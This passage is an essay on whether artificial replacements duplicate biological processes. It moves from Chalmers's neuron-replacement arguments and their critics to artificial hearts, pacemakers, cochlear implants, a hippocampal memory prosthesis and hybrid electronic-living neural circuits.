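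If we gradually replace a stomach with metal in the same way, it breaks down less and less food. This fading of digestion is not puzzling, because digestion involves no judgements about how well it is going. The brain case seems different only because Joe keeps judging that his experience is vivid, so the argument is only as strong as the link between experience and judgement.

Chalmers considers his second version of the argument stronger. Suppose the original person sees red where the silicon copy sees blue. Then two systems somewhere in the series must differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons install the silicon version of that tenth beside the living one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the apple on the person's desk look red to her, then blue, then red again. Since the organization stays the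 same, she carries on as before and notices nothing. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that someone paying full attention could miss such a change. He admits that the argument doesn't cover some cases, including shifts between almost identical shades and copies that run at a different speed.

Chalmers adds that people could in principle do the experiment, and that we already know the subject would report no change. He thinks her report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But we can't learn from it whether the colour changed, because the switch leaves everything that produces her reports as it was. The argument therefore rests on a judgement of plausibility, as Chalmers himself says. He claims only that experience without its usual link to organization is unlikely in the actual world, not that it is inconceivable.

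Chalmers extends the argument beyond chips. He replaces each neuron with a tiny demon, then lets the demons take over one another's work until a single demon is left updating marks on paper, much as in Searle's Chinese room. He concludes that the whole system would have experiences, though the demon would not share them. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject a premise. He answers that a hundred billion neurons would seem just as unlikely a source of experience if we didn't know better.

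This last step also matters for ordinary computers, where one processor does the work of all the neurons in turn. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the power of a system's physical parts to constrain one another, conflicts with this step. Kanai and Ma cite Findlay and colleagues (2024), who argue from that theory that a stored-program computer could reproduce another system's functions completely and still differ from it in experience. A defender of that view could accept that the chip-for-neuron brain is conscious but deny that the program is.

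### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, rejects the starting point. He argues that a computation is a description that an experiencing agent applies to a machine, so performing a computation could not make a machine conscious.

Lerchner begins with the voltage in a circuit, which varies continuously but may settle at certain stable values. He counts that settling as a physical fact, but treating a whole range of voltages as the symbol 1 is a further step, which he calls alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts changes the circuit physically but doesn't change the computation, because somebody has decided to ignore it. The physics also doesn't determine what the symbols are. A device that steps through a fixed series of voltages could be playing a melody, playing it backwards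 or listing share prices, depending on the key one uses to read it.

Lerchner calls whoever supplies the key the mapmaker. The mapmaker needs concepts to assign the symbols to, and Lerchner holds that concepts come from experience. An agent gets the concept of red by picking out what many experiences of red have in common, whereas a program that groups similar images has only found a dense region in its data. On his account, experience has to come before concepts and concepts before computation, so explaining experience by computation reverses the order.

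On this view, the neuron-replacement argument fails at the step where a chip replaces a neuron. Lerchner says that a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical firing preserves somebody's map of the neuron and discards the metabolism that experience requires. Chalmers's chip also handles chemical signals at its edges, but it has no metabolism, and the chemistry between chips is eventually removed. The larger problem is that Lerchner doesn't explain how Joe, a rational being, could be so wrong about what he feels. He says only that the basis of experience has been removed, which is the outcome Chalmers was describing.

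Lerchner doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious. He thinks a synthetic system with the right physical dynamics might be, but because of its physical constitution, not its program. His argument also applies to analog devices. He considers an analog clock to be just moving metal until someone reads the angle of its hands as three o'clock.

Lerchner's argument works best against the idea that a machine feels pain because one of its states is labeled "pain". But Chalmers deliberately leaves meaning out of his definition of computation. His formal states are positions in a pattern, and two bits can go on flipping each other even if nobody thinks of one as a heater and the other as a room. Computation requires concepts under Lerchner's definition, but Chalmers does not need to accept that definition.

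### Two replies

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) accept Lerchner's point that nothing in a voltage makes it stand for a musical note instead of a share price, but they deny that this makes a machine's causal organization depend on an observer as well. Engineers decide what counts as a "high" voltage in a transistor, but once they have decided, the device determines whether that voltage opens the gate and what happens further along the circuit.

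They answer the melody example by asking how the device would respond to a disturbance, the same test they used to exclude codes devised after the event. Suppose someone forces the device's third voltage to a different value. The fourth will stay the same if the device is playing back a recording, but it may change if each voltage helps produce the next. The result is the same whether a listener hears the voltages as Beethoven or a trader reads them as prices.

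Ma and Kanai admit that scientists have to choose which variables to measure and where to draw a system's boundary. An experiment can show that such a choice was wrong if an intervention fails to have the predicted effect, whereas no experiment could show that "share price" was the wrong label. They accept Chalmers's principle but want the system's own dynamics to determine the level at which its organization matters.

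In a reply to Lerchner, *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop (2026) agrees that computation alone cannot produce consciousness but disputes that Lerchner's case for this is new, tracing its claims back to Searle and to Alfred Korzybski's distinction between a map and its territory. Bishop also rejects a premise held by Lerchner's opponents, that a system's mechanism can determine which computation it performs. Bishop argues that someone must still decide what counts as one state, where the system ends and how to match its states to the computation's, because the physical facts alone do not settle these questions.

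A logic gate whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. Bishop is therefore right that the physics doesn't determine which of the two it computes. But pulling either input low pulls the output low under either labeling. Chalmers builds a causal topology from this kind of dependence, and showing that it too is relative to an observer would take a different argument from the one about labels.

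## Artificial hearts and pacemakers

Searle's example of the artificial heart comes from "What Your Computer Can't Know", a 2014 essay for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that computer models are useful in designing artificial hearts but pump nothing, whereas natural and artificial hearts are both physical pumps. He also said we don't yet know how much of the brain's particular chemistry an artificial brain would need. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a blog post that quotes the passage, treats this as the real question about artificial minds. Surgeons already have part of the answer for the heart. Pumping needs none of the heart's own chemistry, but the kidneys seem to depend on some of it.

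*With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* (Bagley, 2026) describes how the makers of the BiVACOR, a current artificial heart, tried dozens of shapes for the rotor and its housing. They used computer simulations of the flow as a guide but relied on tests with real blood to decide, because the models often failed to predict what would happen. Better models might have saved them some testing, but a patient would still have needed the physical pump to stay alive.

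David Cole asks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy whether artificial hearts are simulations or duplicates of hearts. They are not simulations, because they don't represent the states of a heart to anyone. Whether they are duplicates depends on the target kind, and they reproduce some of the heart's processes much better than others.

### How an artificial heart works

A natural heart is two pumps side by side. The right ventricle, a muscular chamber, pushes blood through the lungs at a peak pressure of about 25 millimetres of mercury. The left ventricle pushes it around the rest of the body at about 120. The same blood passes through each in turn, so both must pump almost the same amount. At 5 litres a minute, if the right ventricle pumped one per cent more than the left and nothing corrected it, 3 extra litres would move into the lungs within an hour.

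A *total artificial heart* replaces both ventricles. The surgeon usually leaves the atria, the heart's two upper chambers, and attaches the device to them. The SynCardia is the only model approved in the US. According to *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications*, a 2026 review, it has two air-driven chambers that each eject 70 millilitres per stroke, and four mechanical valves that keep blood flowing in one direction. It can pump up to 9.5 litres a minute. A driver outside the body supplies compressed air through two hoses in the chest wall. Bagley reports that in a ten-year, non-randomised study, 79 per cent of SynCardia patients survived until they could have a transplant, compared with 46 per cent of a control group.

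The BiVACOR pumps blood with a single spinning titanium rotor, which electromagnets hold clear of the walls. Vanes on one side of the rotor drive blood to the lungs, and vanes on the other drive it to the body. The device has no valves and no chambers that squeeze. "We never built an airplane with flapping wings," William Cohn, a surgeon who helped develop it and is now the company's chief medical officer, told Bagley. He had given up on copying the beat because a heart that beats 100 times a minute goes through 144,000 cycles a day, or more than 50 million a year, and membranes and valves wear out under that load.

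Another arrangement uses two separate rotary pumps of a type that doctors normally use to assist a natural heart. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia teen is thriving at home without a heart* (2026) describes Andrew Miles, a 19-year-old who was living at home with two of these pumps while he waited for a transplant. His surgeon had removed part of the ventricles before fitting the pumps.

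Artificial hearts built from bags that fill with air, a floating rotor or a pair of separate pumps use very different mechanisms, but they all keep blood moving through the lungs and then the body at workable pressures, which is enough to make them duplicates of the heart as a pump. Balancing the flow between the left and right sides proved easier than many engineers had feared. Over about eight and a half years, Cohn and his colleagues replaced the hearts of 68 large animals with pairs of continuous-flow pumps. Only 30 of the animals lived longer than a week, but infections and clots caused more trouble than imbalance did. Each pump passed on more blood when more arrived, which helped keep the two sides balanced.

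This automatic adjustment also helps human patients. In Healio's *New class of total artificial heart implanted successfully for first time* (2024), Joseph Rogers, who led the US trial of the BiVACOR, said that the first patient's device pumped 8 to 9 litres a minute. When the man walked, the flow rose to as much as 12 litres without any change to the settings, because exercise sent more blood back to the pump. A natural ventricle also pumps more when more blood arrives, but it does so because stretched muscle contracts harder. The BiVACOR therefore duplicates the natural heart's response but not the mechanism behind it. It still can't grow stronger with training, as O'Gorman pointed out in The Hedgehog Review, but that is a different process.

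A definition of pumping also needs slightly more than flow and pressure. In 1969 the surgeon Denton Cooley implanted the first artificial heart in a person, and the patient's circulation was excellent at first. But the pump destroyed his red blood cells so quickly that his kidneys failed, and after 64 hours Cooley's team replaced it with a donor heart. The device moved blood at the right rate and pressure but didn't deliver it in a usable state. If the target kind is "supplying the organs with usable blood", the device duplicated the process badly or only briefly.

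### Is the pulse part of the process?

The BiVACOR's rotor can spin at a constant speed, in which case the patient's blood pressure does not vary at all, Rogers said. It can also speed up and slow down rhythmically to produce an artificial pulse. Because doctors can choose between the two, they have to consider whether the pulse serves the body or is a side effect of pumping with muscle.

Some patients have lived for more than a decade with continuous-flow pumps that assist the left ventricle, but their own hearts often still produce some pulse. Stronger evidence that people can survive for a while without a pulse comes from 2011, when Cohn and his colleague O. H. Frazier replaced the heart of a dying man, Craig Lewis, with two continuous-flow pumps. Lewis lived for more than a month without a pulse, but a single case is not enough to establish whether lacking one causes slow damage.

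The BiVACOR patients provide less evidence than one might expect about whether organs need a pulse, because their doctors could vary the rotor's speed to give them a pulse that could be felt at the wrist. Ordinary blood-pressure cuffs and pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood, depend on a pulse, and Bagley notes that this one allowed them to work normally.

The results so far cover only a few people. The company BiVACOR says that five patients received the device between July and November 2024, in the first phase of the US trial, and that all five survived to have a transplant. The first patient needed it for eight days, and no patient needed it for longer than about a month, according to Scientific American. On 22 November 2024, surgeons in Sydney implanted the device in a man who became the first person to leave hospital with it, according to Monash University's *Australia’s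 first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success*. He had it for 105 days, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Patient discharged with total artificial heart for first time*.

Two later Australian patients died of bleeding inside the skull several weeks after their operations. An independent review concluded that the device was not to blame and pointed to how their blood pressure and anti-clotting drugs were managed. The device and the drugs are hard to separate completely, because patients with artificial hearts take the drugs partly to stop clots from forming in the pump. Bagley wrote in March 2026 that 15 more patients were due to receive the device in the following months. The early cases show that a rotor can take over the heart's pumping for weeks and, in one man, for over three months. Its designers expect it to last for decades because its parts never touch,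 but these cases are too short to confirm this.

### The hormone that leaves with the ventricles

The heart is also a gland. In 1981 the physiologist Adolfo de Bold and his colleagues injected rats with an extract of atrial muscle, and the rats excreted far more salt and water. The extract contained a natriuretic peptide, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete sodium. Researchers first isolated a related hormone, B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), from pig brains, but the heart's ventricles are the main source of BNP in the blood. They release more of it when too much blood stretches them. BNP relaxes the blood vessels and makes the kidneys excrete salt and water, which reduces the heart's workload.

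Removing the ventricles removes most of this supply. Delgado, Wadia and colleagues (2005), in *Role of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide and Effect of Nesiritide*, studied patients with the AbioCor, an earlier artificial heart, and argued that the sudden loss of BNP impaired the kidneys even though blood flow and pressure were normal. If they were right, an artificial heart can reproduce the circulation and still leave the kidneys without the BNP that the natural heart provided.

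Doctors can replace the hormone with nesiritide, a manufactured form of BNP. *Current and Future Drug and Device Therapies for Pediatric Heart Failure Patients* describes it as identical to the hormone the body produces. *Renal function after implantation of the total artificial heart* reports that Delgado and colleagues gave it to three patients whose kidneys were failing and no longer responded to diuretics, the usual drugs for increasing urine. Their urine output and kidney function improved, even when the infusion started days after surgery. In a later study, all five patients developed kidney trouble after the implant, defined as a drop of at least half in the kidneys' estimated filtering rate or urine output of no more than 30 millilitres an hour. Nesiritide increased their urine output too.

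Neither study had a comparison group, and kidneys can recover from surgery without help. In *Effect of recombinant-BNP-infusions on renal function following total artificial heart-implantation*, Spiliopoulos, Serrano and colleagues (2014) reviewed 22 implants in Duisburg, Germany, and compared the 11 patients who had received BNP directly after the removal of their ventricles with the rest. The first group needed less dialysis (p = 0.008), produced more urine (p = 0.006) and left hospital sooner. Differences this large in dialysis and urine output would be unlikely by chance alone, but the patients had not been randomized, so those who received BNP may have been healthier to begin with or had better care in other ways.

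A randomized trial could have dealt with that problem. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Nesiritide and Renal Function After the Total Artificial Heart* planned to enrol 20 patients, ten with artificial hearts and ten with pumps that left the natural heart in place. Each would receive nesiritide or a placebo, and neither patients nor staff would know which. If the missing hormone was the problem, the drug should have done more for the patients who had lost their ventricles. The trial began in April 2013, and the university ended it in May 2014 because it could not recruit enough patients. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, lists an enrolment of two.

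The case for the hormone rests on a few dozen patients and no completed randomized trial. Given what BNP does in healthy people, its absence could plausibly explain some of the kidney trouble, but nobody knows how much. In the 2026 review of support devices, 26 per cent of 47 patients who lived with a SynCardia for over a year needed dialysis or a similar treatment after the operation. Many such patients already have poor kidney function before surgery, after months or years of heart failure. Nesiritide left the US market in 2018, after a large trial in ordinary heart failure found that it did not improve recovery. That trial doesn't settle whether the drug helps people with artificial hearts, because its patients still had ventricles that produced BNP.

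*Biomarkers in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Device* explains that levels of natriuretic peptides in the blood fall after doctors implant a pump to assist the natural heart. This would be expected if the pump relieves the heart, because the heart releases less of these peptides when it is stretched less. In animals with these pumps, the heart still released one of the peptides when the pressure in the large veins rose. A patient with an assist pump and a patient with an artificial heart might therefore both have low levels, but only the first has a heart that could respond to an overload by releasing more.

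This also limits what an infusion can do. The molecules in the drip duplicate the natural hormone even in the narrow sense, atom for atom, but a drip doesn't speed up when the veins are too full. In the Virginia trial, the planned dose was fixed for 48 hours. The doctors in Duisburg gradually reduced theirs depending on how much urine the patients produced, in effect doing part of the regulating that ventricles do for themselves.

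Picard Medical (2026), the parent company of SynCardia's maker, describes its device as taking over "the full functions" of a failing heart. This is accurate only if those functions are limited to circulating blood, because the device does not release BNP. A company could call any product complete by counting only the functions that the product performs.

### What a pacemaker reproduces

A pacemaker raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since it replaces only the signal that makes the heart beat. That signal normally comes from the *sinoatrial node*, a small patch of cells at the top of the right atrium. After each spike, ions moving through the cells' membranes gradually raise the voltage until the next spike begins, so the cells never settle at a resting voltage. Each spike spreads through the heart and makes the muscle contract. Without input from nerves, the node of a healthy young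 adult fires about 100 times a minute. The vagus nerve slows it by releasing acetylcholine, and other nerves speed it up by releasing noradrenaline. When a person is at rest, the vagus has the stronger influence, so the heart beats below that rate.

An implanted pacemaker contains a battery, a timing circuit and usually one or more wires that run to the heart. A typical pulse lasts about half a millisecond at 2 or 3 volts, enough to start an electrical spike in the muscle near the tip of the wire. The heart's own tissue then spreads the spike, and the muscle contracts. If a doctor sets a minimum rate of 60 beats a minute, the device waits one second after each beat and sends a pulse only if no natural beat has occurred.

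Modern pacemakers usually keep time digitally, storing a number that represents the time since the last beat. Their pulses make a real heart contract, so they duplicate the triggering of heartbeats rather than only simulating it. They do not duplicate the way the sinoatrial node produces its rhythm, because they have no cell membrane whose voltage drifts towards a spike.

In some patients the node works but its signal doesn't reach the ventricles. For them, the pacemaker detects each beat of the atria, waits about 150 milliseconds and stimulates the ventricles. The patient's own node still sets the rhythm, and the device replaces only the faulty connection. In another patient, the same model of pacemaker can replace the node as the source of rhythm.

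Early pacemakers sent pulses at a fixed rate, whether the patient was asleep or climbing stairs. *Rate-responsive* pacemakers adjust the rate. Many contain an accelerometer, which detects body movement. Others pass a tiny current across the chest and use changes in electrical resistance to estimate how much air the patient is breathing. These sensors only partly replace the nerves that normally regulate heart rate. For example, a pacemaker that relies on an accelerometer speeds up the heart when the patient walks, but not when the patient is terrified while sitting still.

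The nerves also change the heart's timing within each breath. A healthy heart beats faster as a person breathes in and slower as they breathe out, a pattern called *respiratory sinus arrhythmia*. It comes largely from brainstem circuits that drive breathing and also influence the vagus nerve. Heart failure weakens the pattern, and a sensor that averages over many breaths can't restore it.

The physicist Alain Nogaret and his colleagues tried to restore it with an artificial version of the brainstem circuit, described in *Silicon central pattern generators for cardiac diseases* (2015). A central pattern generator is a group of neurons that can produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. Theirs consisted of two analog silicon neurons that followed Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations. Each inhibited the other, so their activity alternated. In experiments on rats, an electrode picked up the electrical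 activity of the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, and passed it to the circuit. The circuit then stimulated the vagus nerve at particular points in each breath, which slowed the heart. The researchers could adjust when and how much it slowed.

In *Reverse re-modelling chronic heart failure by reinstating heart rate variability* (2022), Shanks and colleagues paced the hearts of six sheep with heart failure in time with their breathing and six at a steady rhythm, and left five unpaced. The hearts paced with breathing pumped 1.4 litres a minute more than the steadily paced ones, a gain of 20 per cent. The sheep also had fewer pauses in their breathing, and their enlarged heart muscle cells shrank back towards normal size. The researchers planned to test the pacing next in patients in New Zealand. Six treated sheep are too few to predict how well patients would do, but the result suggests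 that the heartbeat's natural variation with breathing, which a steady pacemaker leaves out, is useful.

Restoring the link to breathing reproduces the influence of a brainstem circuit that had controlled when the sinoatrial node sped up and slowed down. It doesn't make the pacemaker a better copy of the node itself. The sheep experiment also compared two rhythms, not two ways of generating a rhythm. A digital chip that received the same signal from the diaphragm and sent pulses at the same moments should have had the same effect on the heart, so the benefit to the sheep is no evidence that the device had to work like neurons.

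### Two accounts of function

Asking what the heart is *for* might settle these questions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors listen to the noise, but few people would say that hearts exist to make it. Philosophers of biology have two main ways of explaining why pumping is the heart's function and making the noise is not.

On the *selected-effect* account, which Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different versions, an organ's function is the effect that explains why natural selection preserved it. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helped animals survive and reproduce, while the thumping sound made no difference. But pumping may not be the heart's only function. Fish hearts, like human hearts, release natriuretic peptides, which help control salt and water, so hearts have probably been doing this for hundreds of millions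 of years. If selection preserved that effect too, an artificial heart performs one of the heart's functions but lacks another.

It is still unclear how the account applies to the link between heartbeat and breathing. Selection may have favoured the link because it reduces the heart's work, or because it sends more blood to the lungs when they are full of fresh air. It may also be a by-product of how the brainstem is wired. The sheep study doesn't show which explanation is right, because an effect that helps a failing heart today may not be why the link evolved.

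Robert Cummins proposed the *causal-role* account in 1975. On his view, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system, so one has to name the ability first. If the ability is circulating blood, the function of the ventricles is to pump. If the ability is regulating the body's fluid, the ventricles have two functions, pumping and releasing the hormone BNP. Even the pulse has a function if the larger system includes a nurse measuring blood pressure.

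Critics object that this view assigns functions too freely, since by the same reasoning the heart's thumping has the function of helping doctors diagnose disease. A defender can accept this and reply that we choose only which ability to consider. Whether a part contributes to that ability is a matter of fact, which an intervention can test. One such test, in outline, is to replace the ventricles with a pump and then add the missing hormone. If the kidneys get worse with normal blood flow and recover with the hormone, the ventricles were contributing something besides pumping.

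On either account, then, "the function of the heart" is too vague to serve as a target kind, because it could mean circulating blood, regulating fluid or something else. A surgeon with a dying patient has good reason to choose circulation, while a kidney specialist treating the same patient a week later may have good reason to choose fluid balance. They can disagree about whether the artificial heart is a duplicate without either being wrong about the device.

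Applying the selected-effect account to the copy as well as the original raises a further difficulty, because an artificial heart has no ancestors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske used a similar requirement to argue against machine minds. He compared them to Swampman, an imaginary creature that lightning creates by accident and that matches a human being molecule for molecule. Swampman would seem to have beliefs, but Dretske thought he had none because he lacked the right history.

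The requirement gives odd results for pumping, whether or not it holds for beliefs. If lightning struck a swamp and produced a perfect human heart, the heart would have no function on the strict selected-effect account, yet a surgeon could transplant it and the patient would recover. Supporters can extend the account to artificial hearts by counting what the designers selected them for, but the swamp heart would still have no function because nobody designed it. Judging duplication doesn't require this extension. Evolutionary history can help to decide which of the natural heart's effects matter, but whether a copy produces those effects depends on how it works now.

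The same distinction applies to natural hearts. On the selected-effect account, the first BiVACOR patient's own heart still had the function of pumping, because hearts were selected for pumping, but it could no longer pump enough blood to keep him alive.

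## Neural prostheses and electronic neurons wired into living circuits

A device that replaces part of the nervous system can succeed while doing a rather different job from the original, because the brain learns to use the signals it gets. So a deaf person's ability to follow a conversation with an implant doesn't by itself show that the implant has duplicated what the ear did. An artificial heart has less leeway, because the patient soon dies if it pumps badly.

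### From sound to electrode pulses

In a healthy ear, sound makes the basilar membrane vibrate. This strip of tissue runs along the cochlea, the coiled part of the inner ear, and each place on it responds most strongly to a particular frequency. Hair cells along the membrane turn the vibration into chemical signals, which make the fibres of the auditory nerve fire. Most severe deafness comes from losing hair cells, but a surgeon can thread a row of electrodes into the cochlea to stimulate the nerve directly.

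Rosskothen‐Kuhl and Schnupp (2026), in *Rethinking Cochlear Implants*, describe the scheme that has dominated these devices for over thirty years. In outline, it works like this:

1. A microphone outside the head picks up the sound, and a digital processor splits it into frequency bands.
2. For each band, the processor calculates the envelope, which is the relatively slow rise and fall in the strength of the sound. It discards the fine structure, the rapid oscillation inside the envelope.
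3. The processor transmits the result through the skin to the implanted electronics.
4. Each electrode delivers brief pulses of current at a fixed rate, and the pulses are larger when the envelope of its band is higher. The electrodes take turns so that their currents don't interfere.
5. The pulses make nearby nerve fibres fire.

A cochlear implant bypasses the basilar membrane and the hair cells, and much of what they did is lost. A healthy ear handles a range of 120 decibels between the faintest and the loudest tolerable sound, while the currents an implant user can use span only 8 to 20 decibels. An implant has 12 to 24 electrodes, but current spreads through the salty fluid of the cochlea, so users can often tell apart only about eight channels, compared with about 40 independent frequency bands in a normal ear.

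The timing is also different. Healthy nerve fibres tend to fire in step with the sound wave, and listeners can locate a sound from a difference of 25 to 70 microseconds between its arrival at the two ears. The implant's pulses come at fixed moments regardless of the sound wave's timing. At the usual rates of 900 to 1,500 pulses a second, a spike can be off by up to 333 to 555 microseconds.

Despite all this, many of the more than one million people with implants can talk on the telephone. Eight to twelve channels are usually enough to understand speech, although most patients need many months of practice. Melodies remain hard for them, as do tonal languages such as Chinese, in which pitch can change a word's meaning. The implant therefore duplicates the triggering of nerve spikes, roughly sorted by frequency, but not the conversion of vibration into nerve signals, and it reproduces the fine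 timing of those signals badly. Patients understand speech again partly because their brains make up for what is missing.

The brain's adjustment may also reduce the benefit of a better device. Rats deafened soon after birth and later given implants that delivered precisely timed pulses to both ears detected time differences between the ears as well as normal rats do. Human patients tested with precisely timed pulses did much worse, with a median threshold of about 258 microseconds. Rosskothen‐Kuhl and Schnupp suspect that long exposure to misleading pulses teaches patients' brains to ignore the timing. If so, giving an experienced implant user a closer copy of the ear's signals might not help much at first.

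### Predicting the output of the hippocampus

*A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (Berger, Hampson and colleagues, 2011) describes a more ambitious device, a prosthesis for the hippocampus, which is needed for forming new memories. Neurons in a hippocampal region called CA3 send signals to neurons in another region called CA1. The prosthesis is meant to rebuild such connections in a form that the remaining healthy circuitry can respond to. It records spikes from CA3, calculates which spikes CA1 should produce in response, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern.

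The calculation uses a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model. For each CA1 neuron, it adds up three quantities:

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)

Here u is the effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own earlier spikes, and ε is random noise. The model predicts a spike whenever w reaches a threshold. To calculate u, the model gives each incoming spike a weight that depends on how long ago it arrived. Pairs of spikes also get weights, because two spikes close together may have more or less than twice the effect of one. The researchers choose the weights that best fit recordings from the animal or patient.

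The quantity w resembles a membrane voltage, but the model contains no ion channels or synapses. Two hippocampi with different internal mechanisms could yield the same weights if they turned the same inputs into the same outputs. At best, then, the device duplicates the relation between CA1's input and output spikes.

The clearest test of replacement used rats that had learned a memory task. Researchers chemically disrupted the connection between CA3 and CA1 in the rats' brains. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, these rats succeeded on fewer than half of the trials without the prosthesis and on more than 90 per cent with it.

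The human experiments instead tested whether stimulation based on the model could improve memory. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients saw an image, waited, and then picked it out from four or five. Stimulation improved their performance by 37 per cent over baseline. In a second test, they had to recognize photographs up to 75 minutes after seeing them, and performance improved by 35 per cent.

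But the patients' own connections from CA3 to CA1 were still there, so the stimulation added to what the hippocampus was doing. In Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), Hampson described it as working "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it". The boost is good evidence that the pattern of pulses matters, particularly since random patterns left performance the same or made it worse, but it gives little reason to think the device could take over if the connection failed.

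Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, compared model-based stimulation with no stimulation and with random or mismatched patterns in a larger group of 25 patients. Patients with no history of head injury recognized 81 per cent of the images after model-based stimulation, 71 per cent after none and 72 per cent after random or mismatched patterns. Those with a history of serious head injury scored 81, 71 and 60 per cent respectively. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the researchers left out pictures of buildings after finding that one type of stimulation always worsened memory for them.

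That type of stimulation did not depend on CA3's activity at the time. The researchers worked out a fixed pattern in advance for each category of image, such as animals or tools, and delivered it when the patient looked at a picture from that category. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested these patterns on 14 patients. Across 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in nine and got significantly worse in five. Patterns for the wrong category produced seven improvements and nine declines. Because each combination involved so few trials, the experiment had only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and these counts are weak evidence about whether the patterns carried anything specific to animals or tools.

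Even if they had worked perfectly, fixed patterns would not have duplicated the connection from CA3 to CA1, because that connection's output depends on its input and a fixed pattern stays the same whatever CA3 does. The MIMO model in the 2018 experiment did calculate its patterns live. In another study, *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, patterns derived from trained rats improved the performance of rats that had never learned the task with delays. Patterns from other rats can evidently help a memory form without a device that responds to the recipient's own CA3. Improved memory is therefore not enough to show that a prosthesis has reproduced the process it was modelled on.

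### The dynamic clamp

Neuroscientists can replace a much smaller part of the nervous system, such as one type of ion channel in one cell. In 1993 Andrew Sharp and his colleagues, including Eve Marder and Larry Abbott, described a method for this that they called the *dynamic clamp*. Hugh Robinson and Nobufumi Kawai developed the same idea independently. An electrode inside a living neuron measures its voltage, and a computer calculates the current that the missing channels would pass at that voltage:

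I = g (E − V)

This is the earlier formula for the sodium current with its sign reversed, because current into the cell now counts as positive. V is the measured voltage and g is the conductance. An amplifier sends the calculated current into the cell, which changes the voltage. The computer then measures the new voltage and the cycle repeats. The set-up in *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* completed 10,000 cycles a second.

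For example, suppose g is 10 nanosiemens, E is +50 millivolts and the cell is at −50 millivolts. The computer sets the current to 1 nanoampere. If something then pushes the cell to −20 millivolts and g stays the same, the current falls to 0.7 nanoamperes. An ordinary current source would keep delivering 1 nanoampere. In practice g also changes with voltage, and the computer calculates those changes from further equations, as in the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

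*Resurgent Na+ Current Offers Noise Modulation in Bursting Neurons* is a clear example of removal and replacement. The experimenters blocked the sodium channels in bursting neurons from the brainstem with tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, and the spikes stopped. With the poison still present, they switched on a computed sodium current, and after they adjusted its strength, the neurons fired in bursts again.

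These were real spikes, because the neuron's own membrane voltage rose sharply and fell back, and its own potassium channels helped bring it down. The computer replaced only the sodium current. The experimenters tuned that current until the bursts returned, so the result doesn't show that the artificial current matched the natural one in every respect.

In a dynamic clamp, the computer mirrors the effects of extra channels without adding any to the membrane. *Complex excitability and “flipping" of granule cells* used the technique to give neurons "extra" channels, and calls that wording loose for this reason. The current also enters at the tip of the electrode, while natural channels are spread over the cell, and its charge needn't be carried by sodium ions. The type of ion can matter because a computed calcium current can change the voltage as a real one would, but it lets in no calcium,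 which cells use to trigger other things, including the release of chemicals onto their neighbours.

### Electronic neurons in living rhythms

The same equipment can connect a living neuron to an entire artificial one. Sharp and his colleagues used it to make two neurons from a crustacean's stomach ganglion, which were not naturally connected, inhibit each other. Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992), in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, connected model neurons running on a digital signal-processing board to a living network. The model neurons affected the living ones through artificial synapses whose conductances behaved much like those of natural synapses. Since the experimenters knew everything about the model neurons, they could change one property at a time and observe the effect on the rest of the network.

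In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000), Attila Szűcs and his colleagues used an analog device instead. They worked on the lobster's pyloric circuit, a group of 14 neurons that drives foregut muscles in a repeating cycle. The intact circuit fires in regular bursts, but its neurons often fire irregularly when isolated. The researchers built an electronic neuron that reproduced these firing patterns and connected it in both directions to living pyloric neurons whose network rhythm they had impaired. With suitable coupling, the characteristic rhythm returned.

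The rhythm came back even when the electronic neuron was set to oscillate irregularly, which makes its return harder to interpret. Interactions among several irregular cells can produce a regular rhythm, so the electronic neuron may restore the rhythm without firing exactly as the missing neurons would have. We can be somewhat confident that it duplicates their contribution to keeping the living cells synchronized.

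In an experiment published in 2002, Gwendal Le Masson and his colleagues replaced part of a circuit in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. In an intact brain, a relay neuron that receives signals from the eye excites inhibitory neurons, which then inhibit the relay neuron. The researchers kept living relay neurons in a dish, where this loop was missing. They supplied artificial versions of the eye's signals and connected an artificial inhibitory neuron to the relay neuron in both directions.

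The circuit regained its ability to pass signals on or hold them back. When the inhibitory feedback was weak, the relay neuron's spikes followed the signals from the eye fairly closely. When the experimenters strengthened the feedback past a critical value, the circuit tended to oscillate, and the relay neuron's output no longer matched its input. In a whole animal, this would cut the cortex off from what the eyes see, much as happens in sleep. Noradrenaline, which the brain releases in states of arousal, made the relay neuron's output follow its input more closely again. All of these effects required the artificial inhibitory neuron to respond to the living cell, so the experiment tests the artificial neuron's role better than restoring a single rhythm would.

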